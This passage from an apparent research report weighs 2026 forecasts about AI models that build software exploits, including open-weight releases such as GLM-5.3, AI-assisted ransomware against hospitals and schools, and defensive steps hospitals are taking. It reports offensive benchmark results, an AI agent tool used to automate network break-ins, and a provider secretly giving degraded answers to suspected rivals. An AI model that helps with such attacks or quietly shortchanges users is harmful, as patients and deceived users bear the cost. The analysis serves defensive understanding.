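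Whether a rival model matches Mythos Preview also depends on which skill is compared. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits, so exploit development is the fairer test.

### The "Chinese competitor" and the "reconstructions"

The report supported its forecasts with claims that, in May 2026, a Chinese competitor was "potentially already operational" and "open-source reconstructions" of the model were gaining ground. TechTarget quotes both claims without naming a project, so any identification is a guess, but each has a likely candidate.

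The competitor was probably 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, 360 claimed to be discovering vulnerabilities with AI on a scale approaching Anthropic's, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. In June its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a system called Tulongfeng as the "Chinese Mythos". He said it had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105, but admitted that the system was 20–30% less capable than American models, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*.

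Only about 3% of the claimed flaws had been confirmed. The rest may be real, and Anthropic's own total in April was also largely an extrapolation, but outsiders could test Anthropic's model. *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that both overseas access to 360's tools and their verification remained unclear. The Decoder also saw no way to check Zhou's claims without independent tests. The report was right to write "potentially" because a competitor existed, but nobody outside 360 has shown that it was as good as Mythos Preview.

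The best-known reconstruction is OpenMythos, which its makers call a "theoretical reconstruction" based only on public research and speculation. The makers, who have no connection with Anthropic, guessed how Mythos Preview is built and wrote code for a model with that structure. But a model can't do anything useful until it is trained, and training one of this class takes an enormous amount of computing power. If Health-ISAC and Quest had this project in mind, the model they meant copied a supposed design but not the ability to carry out attacks.

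### Who could use what, and when?

The main releases of 2026 gave people very different kinds of access:

| Model and developer | Date | Who could use it | Limits on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic | April 7 | Selected organisations | Vetting, and Anthropic can cut off users |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI | April | The public | Safeguards on the public version |
| Fable 5, Anthropic | June 9, withdrawn June 12 | The public | A weaker model answers risky requests |
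| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | June | Anyone, by download | None that Z.ai can enforce on copies |
| Tulongfeng, 360 | June | Unclear outside China | Unclear |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July | Anyone, by download | None that Moonshot can enforce on copies |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Late August | Anyone, by download | None that Z.ai can enforce on copies |

OpenAI was the first to catch up with Mythos Preview on one measure. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 was nearly level with it on AISI's simulated company network, though far behind at exploits. OpenAI also runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which Just Security describes as a parallel to Project Glasswing.

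By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the same simulated attack, the best in 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's counterpart to AISI. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions, so ordinary customers might not be able to get the same results.

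Anthropic's publicly available Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The June 12 export order came after Amazon warned the White House about a failure in those safeguards.

A successor, Fable 5.1, came out on September 1. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested it on building web applications, where it passed 58 of 63 runs, and remarked that "it does security work now". These tests don't show how it compares with Mythos Preview at exploits.

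OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, met similar resistance in June, when the government asked the company to stagger its release, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. American developers released more capable models to the public through the year, but they could still refuse requests or close accounts.

### Did a Chinese company catch up?

The first claims that a similar model had appeared were premature. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June, and Mint repeated a report that it could match American models at finding security bugs. Part of the evidence was a test by Semgrep, a security company. It measured how well models find a flaw that matters to hospitals, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a particular record. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, against 37% and 28% for two set-ups using Anthropic's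 coding tool, on a measure that combines how many real flaws a model finds with how few false alarms it raises.

However, Semgrep's own system scored between 53% and 61%, and eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that it used a workflow built for the purpose. The software around a model could therefore matter more than the choice of model. The test also covered only finding one type of flaw, not building an exploit for it.

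UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a more careful estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warned that it could not predict from these figures whether open models would make as large a jump as Mythos Preview had.

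In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came closer to the leading models but still trailed them. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it did not gain complete control through any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the leading models did so through about 20 on average. But it completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and from this AISI drew the same conclusion about small, weakly defended networks as it had about Mythos Preview in April. A small clinic might therefore have had reason to worry about a downloadable model even before GLM-5.3 came out.

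Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic then tested it against Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). The difference could easily be due to chance.

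Z.ai's own figures are less flattering to its model, partly because it chose a harder opponent, the newer Mythos 5:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, progress towards an exploit | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Exploit tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Exploit tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported these numbers, which come from Z.ai alone. The 54.4% is compatible with Anthropic's result of about 12% because Z.ai gave credit for partial progress toward an exploit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Together, the figures put GLM-5.3 about level with April's Mythos and clearly behind its successor.

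Anthropic researchers reached the same conclusion on September 29. They had expected other developers to produce models with Mythos Preview's abilities, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that "those models have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to present open-weight rivals as dangerous, but it gains little by announcing that a free model nearly equals one it kept from the public. NIST, the American government body that houses CAISI, largely agrees. It estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before mid-August is mid-April, just after Mythos Preview appeared.

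There is less evidence on attacks against whole networks. The testing company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment. The Straits Times gives no figure for Mythos Preview on those tests, so the results don't show whether GLM-5.3 matches it there.

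The forecast came true early for exploits. Z.ai published the weights less than five months after Anthropic's announcement and about three and a half months after the report. The report's reference to "Chinese firms" was too broad, since Moonshot fell short and 360 has shown little. According to The Decoder, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, had expected a Chinese Mythos-class model before the first quarter of 2027, which was too cautious, at least if the standard is Mythos Preview.

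The speed of Z.ai's progress is perhaps more worrying than the date. In about two months, its models' hacking skill went from roughly the level of Opus 4.6, which almost never built an exploit unaided, to roughly that of Mythos Preview. Z.ai says on its model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2, that all the gains came from further training, and that hacking skill "developed faster than we expected".

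### Did unregulated models spread across the internet?

This forecast is harder to judge because Health-ISAC didn't specify how capable the models had to be. If any downloadable model that finds vulnerabilities counts, the forecast was nearly true when it was made, since small open models could already recognise some flaws with expert help. If only Mythos-class models count, it came true in late August with the release of GLM-5.3, within the predicted "mid-to-late 2026". The same release settled both forecasts, which explains how unregulated tools could arrive as early as predicted.

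"Unregulated" is a fair description of GLM-5.3 for an attacker with a copy. Z.ai screened risky requests, trained the model to reject malicious tasks and reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users, but it can enforce those measures only on its own service. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack tasks it was given. Z.ai also publicly cited safety as a reason for its delay. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had done so before.

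Copies of Z.ai's model certainly spread. Its page has recorded 410,074 downloads in a month, although one user or automated system can account for many of those. The page lists 37 compressed versions and three that other people had trained further. The full model has 753 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Even at one byte each, they would fill about 750 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most people would have to rent machines or pay somebody else to run it.

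Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two publicly known flaws in eight hours, for only $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and with 20 minutes of human attention. The result bears directly on the exposure window because the flaws were already public. It is weaker evidence of what amateurs could do, since the 20 minutes came from Anthropic's researchers.

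Other open-weight models also did well at finding flaws. In November the Israeli company A Security planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of several practice web applications and gave seven models the same leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese model, found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, level with or ahead of the models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The DeepSeek model cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. However, all the models worked inside A Security's own attack system, and the test didn't include any of Anthropic's models.

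A hospital may be running one of these models without knowing it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. Most of it presumably has nothing to do with hacking, so investigators can learn very little from downloads of a model like GLM-5.3 about who intends to misuse it.

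Since the autumn, some Chinese companies have begun to limit the spread of these capabilities. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, link these decisions to a draft rule from China's Ministry of Commerce, which would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure and might restrict "world-leading" models generally.

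Health-ISAC and Quest did not foresee this. They expected the technology to escape control from China, as it did with GLM-5.3, but Beijing now seems to want to keep this ability within China. If the rule takes effect, fewer Mythos-class models may become downloadable in 2027 than the events of August suggested, though it would not remove the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

### Does restricting access buy time or concentrate power?

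Supporters of restriction mostly concede that it is temporary, but argue that defenders can use the time. Fasano and colleagues point to the flaws that Project Glasswing found before attackers had a comparable model. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

About 143 days passed between Anthropic's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. According to Cobalt's figures, healthcare organisations took 244 days to resolve half of their serious flaws. At a steady pace, they would have resolved about a third of them before GLM-5.3 became available. The extra time was useful, but it was too short for hospitals to get ready. Restricting access to Mythos accounts for only part of that time, because Z.ai would have needed some time to build its model anyway.

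The Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy institute, argues that restricting access to AI models does more harm than it appears to. A few companies and officials decide who may use the best models, and they can use safety rules for other ends. When Fable 5 first came out, for example, Anthropic gave weaker answers to users who seemed to be training a rival model without telling them, and apologised two days later. The export order may also push other countries towards Chinese models. Meanwhile, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA, the agency that helps organisations defend themselves.

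The secret downgrade was a brief but real abuse of control, and the export order showed how suddenly a defender abroad can lose a tool. The criticism about defence spending is weaker. Anthropic's vetting of customers doesn't require anyone to spend less on defence, and the proposed cut would hurt hospitals just as much if every model were open. The Stimson Center itself accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind.

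Z.ai makes a more self-interested version of the case. It says open-source developers and small security teams need these tools as much as large companies do, and it has promised to audit selected open-source projects. According to The Decoder, 360's Zhou compared the technology to nuclear weapons, which he says keep the peace because both sides have them. Even if that is true between governments, it does not protect a hospital, because a ransomware gang has no reason to fear that its victim owns a similar model.

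The most serious objection for healthcare is that hospitals were left out of the access programmes. Just Security, which supports a head start for defenders, lists them among the organisations that had no early access and couldn't afford the best defences or replace old systems. It expects many of these organisations to move to services run by a few large companies that did have early access. That would probably make them safer from this kind of attack, but also more dependent on suppliers whose failure could affect many hospitals at once.

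Open weights would not solve this problem either, because a hospital that used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in its laboratory results system would still have to wait for the maker to patch it.

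## Have AI-assisted attacks on healthcare increased?

Ransomware groups claimed far more attacks on healthcare in the summer of 2026 than in the months before Health-ISAC and Quest published their report. Some attackers were using AI against the sector, but nobody has shown that AI caused the rise. Attacks had been increasing since late 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and changes in the ransomware business could explain much of the later increase.

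### Ransomware claims before and after the report

Most ransomware groups run websites where they name their victims and threaten to publish stolen data. Several companies count these claims. Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, has detailed figures for healthcare. Its healthcare category includes drug makers, billing companies and health technology firms as well as hospitals and clinics.

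| Period | Attacks on healthcare | Attacks per day |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 276 | 1.5 |
| July–December 2025 | 360 | 2.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 410 | 2.3 |
| July–September 2026 | about 306 | 3.3 |

The two middle rows come from TechTarget's *Healthcare ransomware attacks surge 14% amid growing cyberthreats* (2026). The first row is the remainder of the 636 attacks that SiliconANGLE (2026) reports for all of 2025. The last row is a total calculated from a daily rate in National Law Review's *Ransomware Attacks Against the Health Care Industry Doubled Over the Past Year* (2026).

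In July to September, the first full quarter after the report, attacks on healthcare rose about 40% from the previous quarter and were more than double the number a year earlier. The doubling partly reflects a low starting point. SiliconANGLE reports that attacks on hospitals and other providers had been falling until the third quarter of 2025, then jumped by 50% in the fourth. That jump came months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

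Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026) recorded a 14% fall in healthcare attacks in the first quarter of 2026, excluding those on businesses that provide no direct care. Over the first half of the year, attacks on providers rose only 3% worldwide and fell by more than 7% in the United States, while attacks on healthcare businesses rose 36%. In the summer, American healthcare attacks rose 64% in a single quarter, to 185.

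Most of these attacks have been claimed by criminals but not confirmed by victims. Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks across all sectors from July to September, and victims had confirmed only 247 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). National Law Review describes the healthcare attacks as confirmed, but that must be a mistake, because they outnumber the confirmed attacks in all sectors combined.

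Many victims say nothing in public, so a low confirmation rate doesn't mean that the other claims are false. By October 2025, victims had confirmed 74 of the 257 attacks on American healthcare in the first nine months of that year, according to BetaNews' *Ransomware attacks on healthcare businesses increase 30 percent* (2025). Healthcare businesses seem especially unlikely to confirm attacks. Comparitech's *Q1 ransomware roundup* (2026) logged 81 attacks on them in early 2026, of which five were confirmed.

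Groups also tend to leave out victims who pay quickly, so the number of claims can rise just because fewer victims pay. This effect is probably small. One estimate is that 28% of victims paid in 2025. If that had fallen to 20%, the share who refused would have risen from 72% to 80%, and claims by only 11%.

Other companies agree that the summer was busy, but they disagree on how sharp the increase was. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that Check Point, a security company, counted 2,830 victims across all sectors, the most in any quarter on record. Nord Security counted 2,894, only 8.6% more than in the previous quarter, whereas Comparitech's total rose 27%. Comparitech's 40% rise for healthcare may therefore be a high estimate too.

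Forescout counted 461 ransomware claims against healthcare providers worldwide from January to August 2026, Help Net Security reports. It also counted 300 claims by hacktivists, who attack for political reasons. Forescout gives no figure for an earlier period, so these counts don't show whether such claims are increasing.

Most companies that publish these counts sell protection against attacks, and insurers that publish similar figures sell cover for the damage. They have little reason to invent attacks, because rivals can check the same criminal websites. But they can attract more customers by choosing the most alarming comparison, such as "more than doubled" instead of "up 8.6%".

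### The health department's count

Reported breaches of health information have fallen so far in 2026, according to the US health department's figures. Its Office for Civil Rights (OCR) lists breaches that affect 500 or more people on a public website, the breach portal. These include staff errors as well as hacking. The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Data Breach Statistics* (2026) counts 252 from January to April 2026, 9.5% fewer than a year earlier. By late August there were 529, also fewer than in the same months of 2025, although they affected more people.

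Subtracting 252 from 529 would not give a reliable total for May to August, because OCR was still adding breaches to the earlier months. It had added none during a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 and was slow to catch up.

Late entries can turn an apparent fall in breaches into a rise, as they did for 2025. *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) reported that OCR's data in February 2026 suggested a 4.3% fall in breaches in 2025. The HIPAA Journal now gives 772 breaches for that year in its text, about 4% more than in 2024, and 805 in its table, nearly 9% more. The apparent fall in 2026 could reverse in the same way.

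Even a complete portal would be slow to show whether the warning was right, since organisations can report a breach long after it began. An intruder had been reading records at TriZetto, which handles payments for healthcare providers, since November 2024. The company noticed in October 2025 and reported the breach in February 2026, according to TechTarget's *Biggest healthcare data breaches reported to OCR in 2026, so far* (2026), so it counts as a 2026 breach. The largest breach reported in June, the month after the warning, began with a deceptive email in January.

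One attack can also produce many entries. A 2022 attack on Eye Care Leaders, a supplier of patient record systems, affected at least 39 of its customers, and each reported the breach separately.

People using the portal's data can reach very different conclusions. Fortified Health Security, which also used its own assessments, reported that the number of breaches rose 112% in 2025, according to TechTarget's *2025*. The HIPAA Journal reported an increase of between 4% and 9% for the same year. Fortified's figure is so far from the others that it needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

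Both kinds of count do show a shift toward suppliers. Suppliers were involved in 43% of large healthcare breaches in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 20% from 2009 to 2017 (Rosanes, 2026, *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches*). The two largest breaches reported in June were at suppliers and exposed the records of more than 2.6 million people. Comparitech's figures show that attacks on healthcare businesses grew much faster than attacks on hospitals in the first half of the year.

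Attacks on healthcare very probably increased after May. The ransomware counts are more up to date than the portal, and the rise is too large for a few padded lists to explain.

### Where have attackers used AI?

Criminals were using AI against health organisations well before the warning. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare, and demand money from them.

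IBM found that AI-driven attacks had increased 56% since its previous annual study, according to Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items*. IBM studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, so the increase also predates Mythos Preview.

On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a program that uses several AI agents to carry out the stages of a network break-in. Its developer had published it as a security-testing tool. Attackers had been using it since at least August against many sectors, including healthcare, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as an administrator's, in less than three hours. At that speed, attackers could take control of a hospital's network overnight if no security staff were on duty.

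The FBI did not name any hospital that attackers breached with ARTEX. "Healthcare" might also mean an insurer or a drug company, so the alert confirms attacks on the sector but not a hospital outage.

The alert does support Health-ISAC and Quest's concern about amateurs. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI said ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. But ARTEX has no model of its own, and its users mostly preferred DeepSeek's Flash models to the most capable ones, so restricting Mythos Preview would not have stopped these attackers. The FBI described the Flash models as capable, fairly cheap and lacking visible safeguards.

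Health-ISAC's comparison with Cobalt Strike fits ARTEX better than Mythos Preview. ARTEX's original code disappeared from the software-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but copies and a commercial edition were still available in November. By then researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, though they could not tell how many belonged to criminals.

Some ARTEX users are probably spies rather than extortionists. Microsoft linked ARTEX-assisted campaigns against hundreds of organisations to a China-aligned group, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI sounds alarm over AI hacking tool that can breach US networks* (2026). Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy systems and assessed with moderate confidence that several China-linked groups were responsible. Spies have no reason to announce their victims, so a hospital they broke into would not appear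 in the ransomware counts.

In July, researchers also identified a campaign called JadePuffer, which they believed was the first ransomware attack run entirely by AI. An attack on British schools two months later shows more clearly how investigators recognise AI in an attack.

### How investigators inferred AI use in the schools attack

Between September 10 and 19, 2026, an attacker working with the ransomware group 3AM broke into a network shared by several UK schools and encrypted 37 machines. The security company Bitdefender concluded that a person and an AI model had divided the work (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). It inferred this mostly from the timing of the attacker's commands, and nobody had found a chatbot's records or a confession.

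When a command failed, a revised one usually followed within 40 to 101 seconds, and complete rewrites took no longer than tiny corrections. A person would normally need more time for a complete rewrite, but an AI model can do either in seconds. The gaps were longer when the attacker moved on to a new task, which suggested that a person was choosing the tasks and leaving the model to fix the errors.

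Some earlier commands were simpler and came two to 16 minutes apart, more like the pace of someone reading and considering each result. The investigators could therefore compare the two patterns within the same attack.

The inference is persuasive but not certain, because an experienced attacker with several versions of a command ready could also switch between them quickly. It is also impossible to tell from the timing which model the attacker used, so the case is not evidence that Mythos-class models had reached ransomware groups. Bitdefender could not establish how the attacker first got in. It concluded that these criminals already had the skills and money the attack required.

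In this case, AI seems to have saved the attacker some tedious work without making a new kind of attack possible. That could still matter to hospitals, because a group that spends less time on each victim can attack more of them. Bitdefender said it was the first such case it had documented in Europe and that it expected more in 2027.

### The breach at Quest

There is no public evidence that AI was involved in Quest's own breach, which came five months after the company put its name to the warning.

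The intruder entered Quanum Lab Services Manager, which connects local laboratories with doctors' offices, clinics and hospitals, and accessed patient data that included health information and identifying details. Cybernews reported that the company had contained the threat but that it was unclear whether anyone had copied the data or used ransomware.

The effect on testing was limited. Clients who order tests directly from their own record or laboratory systems could continue as normal, and those who relied on the affected system could use another Quest website or fax. Quest expected to restore full service by October 23, two days after discovering the breach, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US medical lab operator, Quest Diagnostics, reports cyber breach*.

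No count of the people affected appears to have been published by early December. According to Mondaq's *Delayed Notification Of Cyberattacks May Trigger HIPAA Breach Notification Rule*, health organisations must generally notify the health department and the people affected within 60 days of discovering a breach of this kind, even if the investigation is unfinished. For Quest, that period ends around December 20. Quest's earlier breaches vary too much in size to indicate the likely number. One in 2016 exposed the data of about 34,000 people, and one at a debt collection company in 2019 affected about 11.9 million Quest patients.

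Quest said its breach was unrelated to flaws that researchers had found with AI's help in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, according to Associated Press' *Quest Diagnostics reports cyber breach affecting 'certain patient records'* (2026). Companies were rushing to fix those flaws the same week. This seems to be the closest Quest has come to discussing AI. It rules out one possible connection with AI, but the intruder could have used a model in some other way.

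Quest did not say in its first statements how the intruder got in, who was responsible or whether anyone had demanded a ransom, according to NDTV Profit's *Another Healthcare Cyberattack?*. Quest's disclosures are as consistent with a stolen password as with a zero-day.

### The attack on Stryker

Stryker, which makes medical equipment, suffered a much more disruptive attack in 2026. The attackers apparently did not need a new software flaw. They took over an administrator account and used it to wipe about 80,000 devices remotely, according to Quorum Cyber (2026). The attack disrupted manufacturing and orders. Hospitals disconnected from Stryker's services, and some equipment arrived late.

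The attackers already had an account that could send commands to the whole network, so a model that writes exploits would have added little to this attack, and faster patching would probably not have prevented it. Quorum Cyber sells monitoring for this kind of intrusion, so it has an interest in drawing attention to stolen accounts, but Rapid7's figures on poorly protected accounts also support this concern.

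The statistics can also miss attacks like this one. Neither Comparitech nor the breach portal would count it if no ransomware group claimed it and no patient records were exposed, even though it affected hospitals.

### Did AI cause the rise?

Infosecurity Magazine calls AI a "possible explanation" for the record summer because it can make attacks faster and more effective. Ransomware groups have an obvious use for AI, as the schools attack suggests, but other explanations have at least as much evidence behind them.

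Nord Security attributes much of the rise to a recovery from police operations against LockBit, BlackCat and other groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). Those operations had held down attacks in 2025, which made the later increase look steeper. Rivalry between groups may have added to the rise. The two busiest groups are Qilin and The Gentlemen, whose founder appears to have left Qilin after a dispute over money. He then offered the criminals who carry out attacks 90% of each ransom, compared with the usual 70% to 80%.

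The number of active groups also grew, from 91 in the second quarter to 117 in the third, according to Check Point. AI might have made it easier to start a group, but members of a collapsed group might also have formed new ones.

Both leading groups now sometimes steal data without encrypting anything. This takes less effort, so they can attack more victims. The number of claims can also grow faster than the number of outages, because a hospital can usually keep its computers running if its data is only copied.

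The timing doesn't fit a sudden effect from Mythos-class models very well. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, but Check Point's count of victims fell from 1,042 in August to 824 in September. That is only weak evidence, since a group may not name a victim until weeks after the break-in. Figures for the last quarter of 2026 will be a better test.

The best evidence for the report's view is a rise in zero-day attacks. Google recorded 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, according to HeadTopics' *FBI Warns of Artex AI Tool Threatening US Infrastructure*. One would expect such an increase if AI were making zero-days easier to find. But the August figure covers only one month and includes all sectors, and investigators with better tools may also be catching attacks they would once have missed.

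Nord found that attackers were still getting in through stolen passwords, accounts without multifactor authentication and unpatched flaws. This suggests that AI had not yet led attackers to rely mainly on new exploits. AI may still have played a role, since it can help attackers exploit all three weaknesses.

Verizon found that 20% of healthcare breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 began with a vulnerability, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Staff mistakes plague healthcare cybersecurity*. Verizon's next annual report should be more informative. If it covers the following twelve months, a much higher share would support Health-ISAC and Quest's argument, while an unchanged share would suggest that the extra attacks had other causes.

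### Why AI is hard to detect

Investigators at a hospital usually see what an attacker did to its computers but not what was on the attacker's screen. A password typed by a person looks the same as one entered by an AI agent. Code written by a model can look like a competent programmer's work, and an attacker can edit it. The timing analysis in the schools case depended on detailed records of the attacker's commands, which a small clinic may not keep.

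AI companies can sometimes see how an attacker used AI, but only if the attacker used a model they host. Anthropic's report on misuse therefore contains little about attackers who use other companies' models. The organization that was attacked has little reason to report whether AI was used, because patients mainly need to know whether their records were stolen.

No named hospital appears to have lost its systems in an attack publicly tied to a Mythos-class model. The strength of this evidence depends on how often such links become public. Suppose attackers had used these models against 100 hospitals, and each attack had a 2% chance of being publicly tied to a model. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the lack of reports would not be very surprising. With 500 attacks, the chance would be less than one in 20,000.

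The 2% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much lower. Still, the lack of public reports is better evidence against a huge wave of such attacks than against a few dozen. It is weaker evidence for the weeks since September, because investigations take time. Bitdefender published its findings on the schools more than six weeks after the attack ended.

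## What have hospitals done about it?

Hospitals have mostly responded by planning to install patches faster and to limit the damage from attacks that get through. Several health systems have described such plans in public, but none gave figures showing that it now patches faster. Software makers have made the clearest progress, using AI to find and repair flaws in products that many hospitals use. In November 2026, a serious flaw in Java, a programming language used in much business software, forced many hospitals to carry out their plans at short notice.

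### Advice from Health-ISAC

In remarks that Health-ISAC reproduced, Denise Anderson advised security teams to patch faster and to plan for taking devices offline while they do it. If the laboratory results system is offline, wards need paper order forms, a way to get urgent results to the right doctor, and someone to type in the backlog afterwards. Working this way during planned maintenance also gives wards some practice for an attack, although an attack comes without notice and can last for weeks.

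Anderson also wanted hospitals to put "mitigating controls" around suppliers' tools and the legacy systems they can't yet replace. For example, a scanner's manufacturer may have a permanent connection to the machine for servicing. The hospital can close that connection and open it only when an engineer needs it. This doesn't fix any flaws in the scanner, but it gives someone who breaks into the manufacturer's network far fewer chances to reach them.

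Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC and Jason Elrod, the security chief of MultiCare Health System, told Digital Health Insights that healthcare has to get the basics right. "I cannot make all my vulnerable systems invulnerable," Elrod said. He tries instead to make flaws harder to exploit and to limit the damage an intruder can do.

### Defences for when patching fails

Multifactor authentication stops many people who have stolen a password. It does little against an exploit that bypasses the login page of a laboratory results system. But intruders who get in that way often look for an administrator's password next, and the password may be useless to them without the code sent to the administrator's phone. Some criminals trick people into giving them the code too.

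Network segmentation divides a hospital's network into parts and blocks most of the traffic between them. If a hospital has 2,000 machines on an undivided network, an intruder who takes over one can try to attack the other 1,999 directly. If the hospital divides the network into 20 equal parts, the intruder can directly reach only 99 others, plus any the hospital has deliberately left connected. Those remaining connections are the weak point. The laboratory has to send results to the wards, for example, and an intruder may be able to follow the same route.

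Backups let a hospital restore its data without paying a ransom, though they don't keep attackers out. At least one copy has to be somewhere the attacker can't reach, or the ransomware will lock the backups too. If the laboratory system makes a copy every midnight and an attack comes at 6 p.m., the hospital has to recover 18 hours of results from the laboratory's machines or from paper. Testing a backup means restoring a system from it. A hospital that has never done this doesn't know whether the backup works, or whether its wards should prepare for two days or three weeks of working on paper.

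Backups also don't help if criminals steal patient records and threaten to publish them, as the leading ransomware groups now sometimes do without locking anything. Segmentation and multifactor authentication can help because they make the records harder to reach.

### What health systems say they have changed

Executives at several large health systems described their plans to Becker's Hospital Review in May 2026. Luis Taveras, chief digital and information officer at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia, said his team was setting clear expectations with the operations side for same-day patching. This presumably means that departments agree in advance to an interruption on the day a patch arrives, so the IT staff don't have to negotiate each one. His statement doesn't show that Jefferson installs every patch the same day.

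UNC Health in North Carolina had begun telling its clinical and operational teams to expect quicker maintenance windows. It was also coordinating with suppliers that were preparing updates based on their own work with the new models. University Hospitals in Cleveland expected it might eventually have to install changes every night, which it could manage only with fully automated testing. Software would have to check, for example, that the patched laboratory system still sends each result to the right patient. Automated testing suits records systems and office computers better than a scanner whose manufacturer has to approve each update.

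Christ Hospital in Cincinnati was looking for programs it could remove. This gets less attention than fast patching but may be just as useful, because a removed program never needs another patch. Glynn Stanton of Yale New Haven Health put more weight on segmentation and rehearsing for disasters, because some of the old platforms that healthcare depends on will never get patches.

These measures are sensible, but the executives were describing intentions, and they work for large organisations that can afford a senior security team. A county hospital with two IT staff may have changed nothing. Fortified Health Security's July figures don't show the sector as a whole catching up.

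Weiss usually says that the biggest challenge for healthcare security chiefs is a lack of resources. Elrod complained to Digital Health Insights that attackers keep getting new models while he has no budget for new defences. He also criticised employers who see AI mainly as a way to cut staff, and would rather design jobs that a person and an AI tool do together.

### Healthcare's way into Project Glasswing

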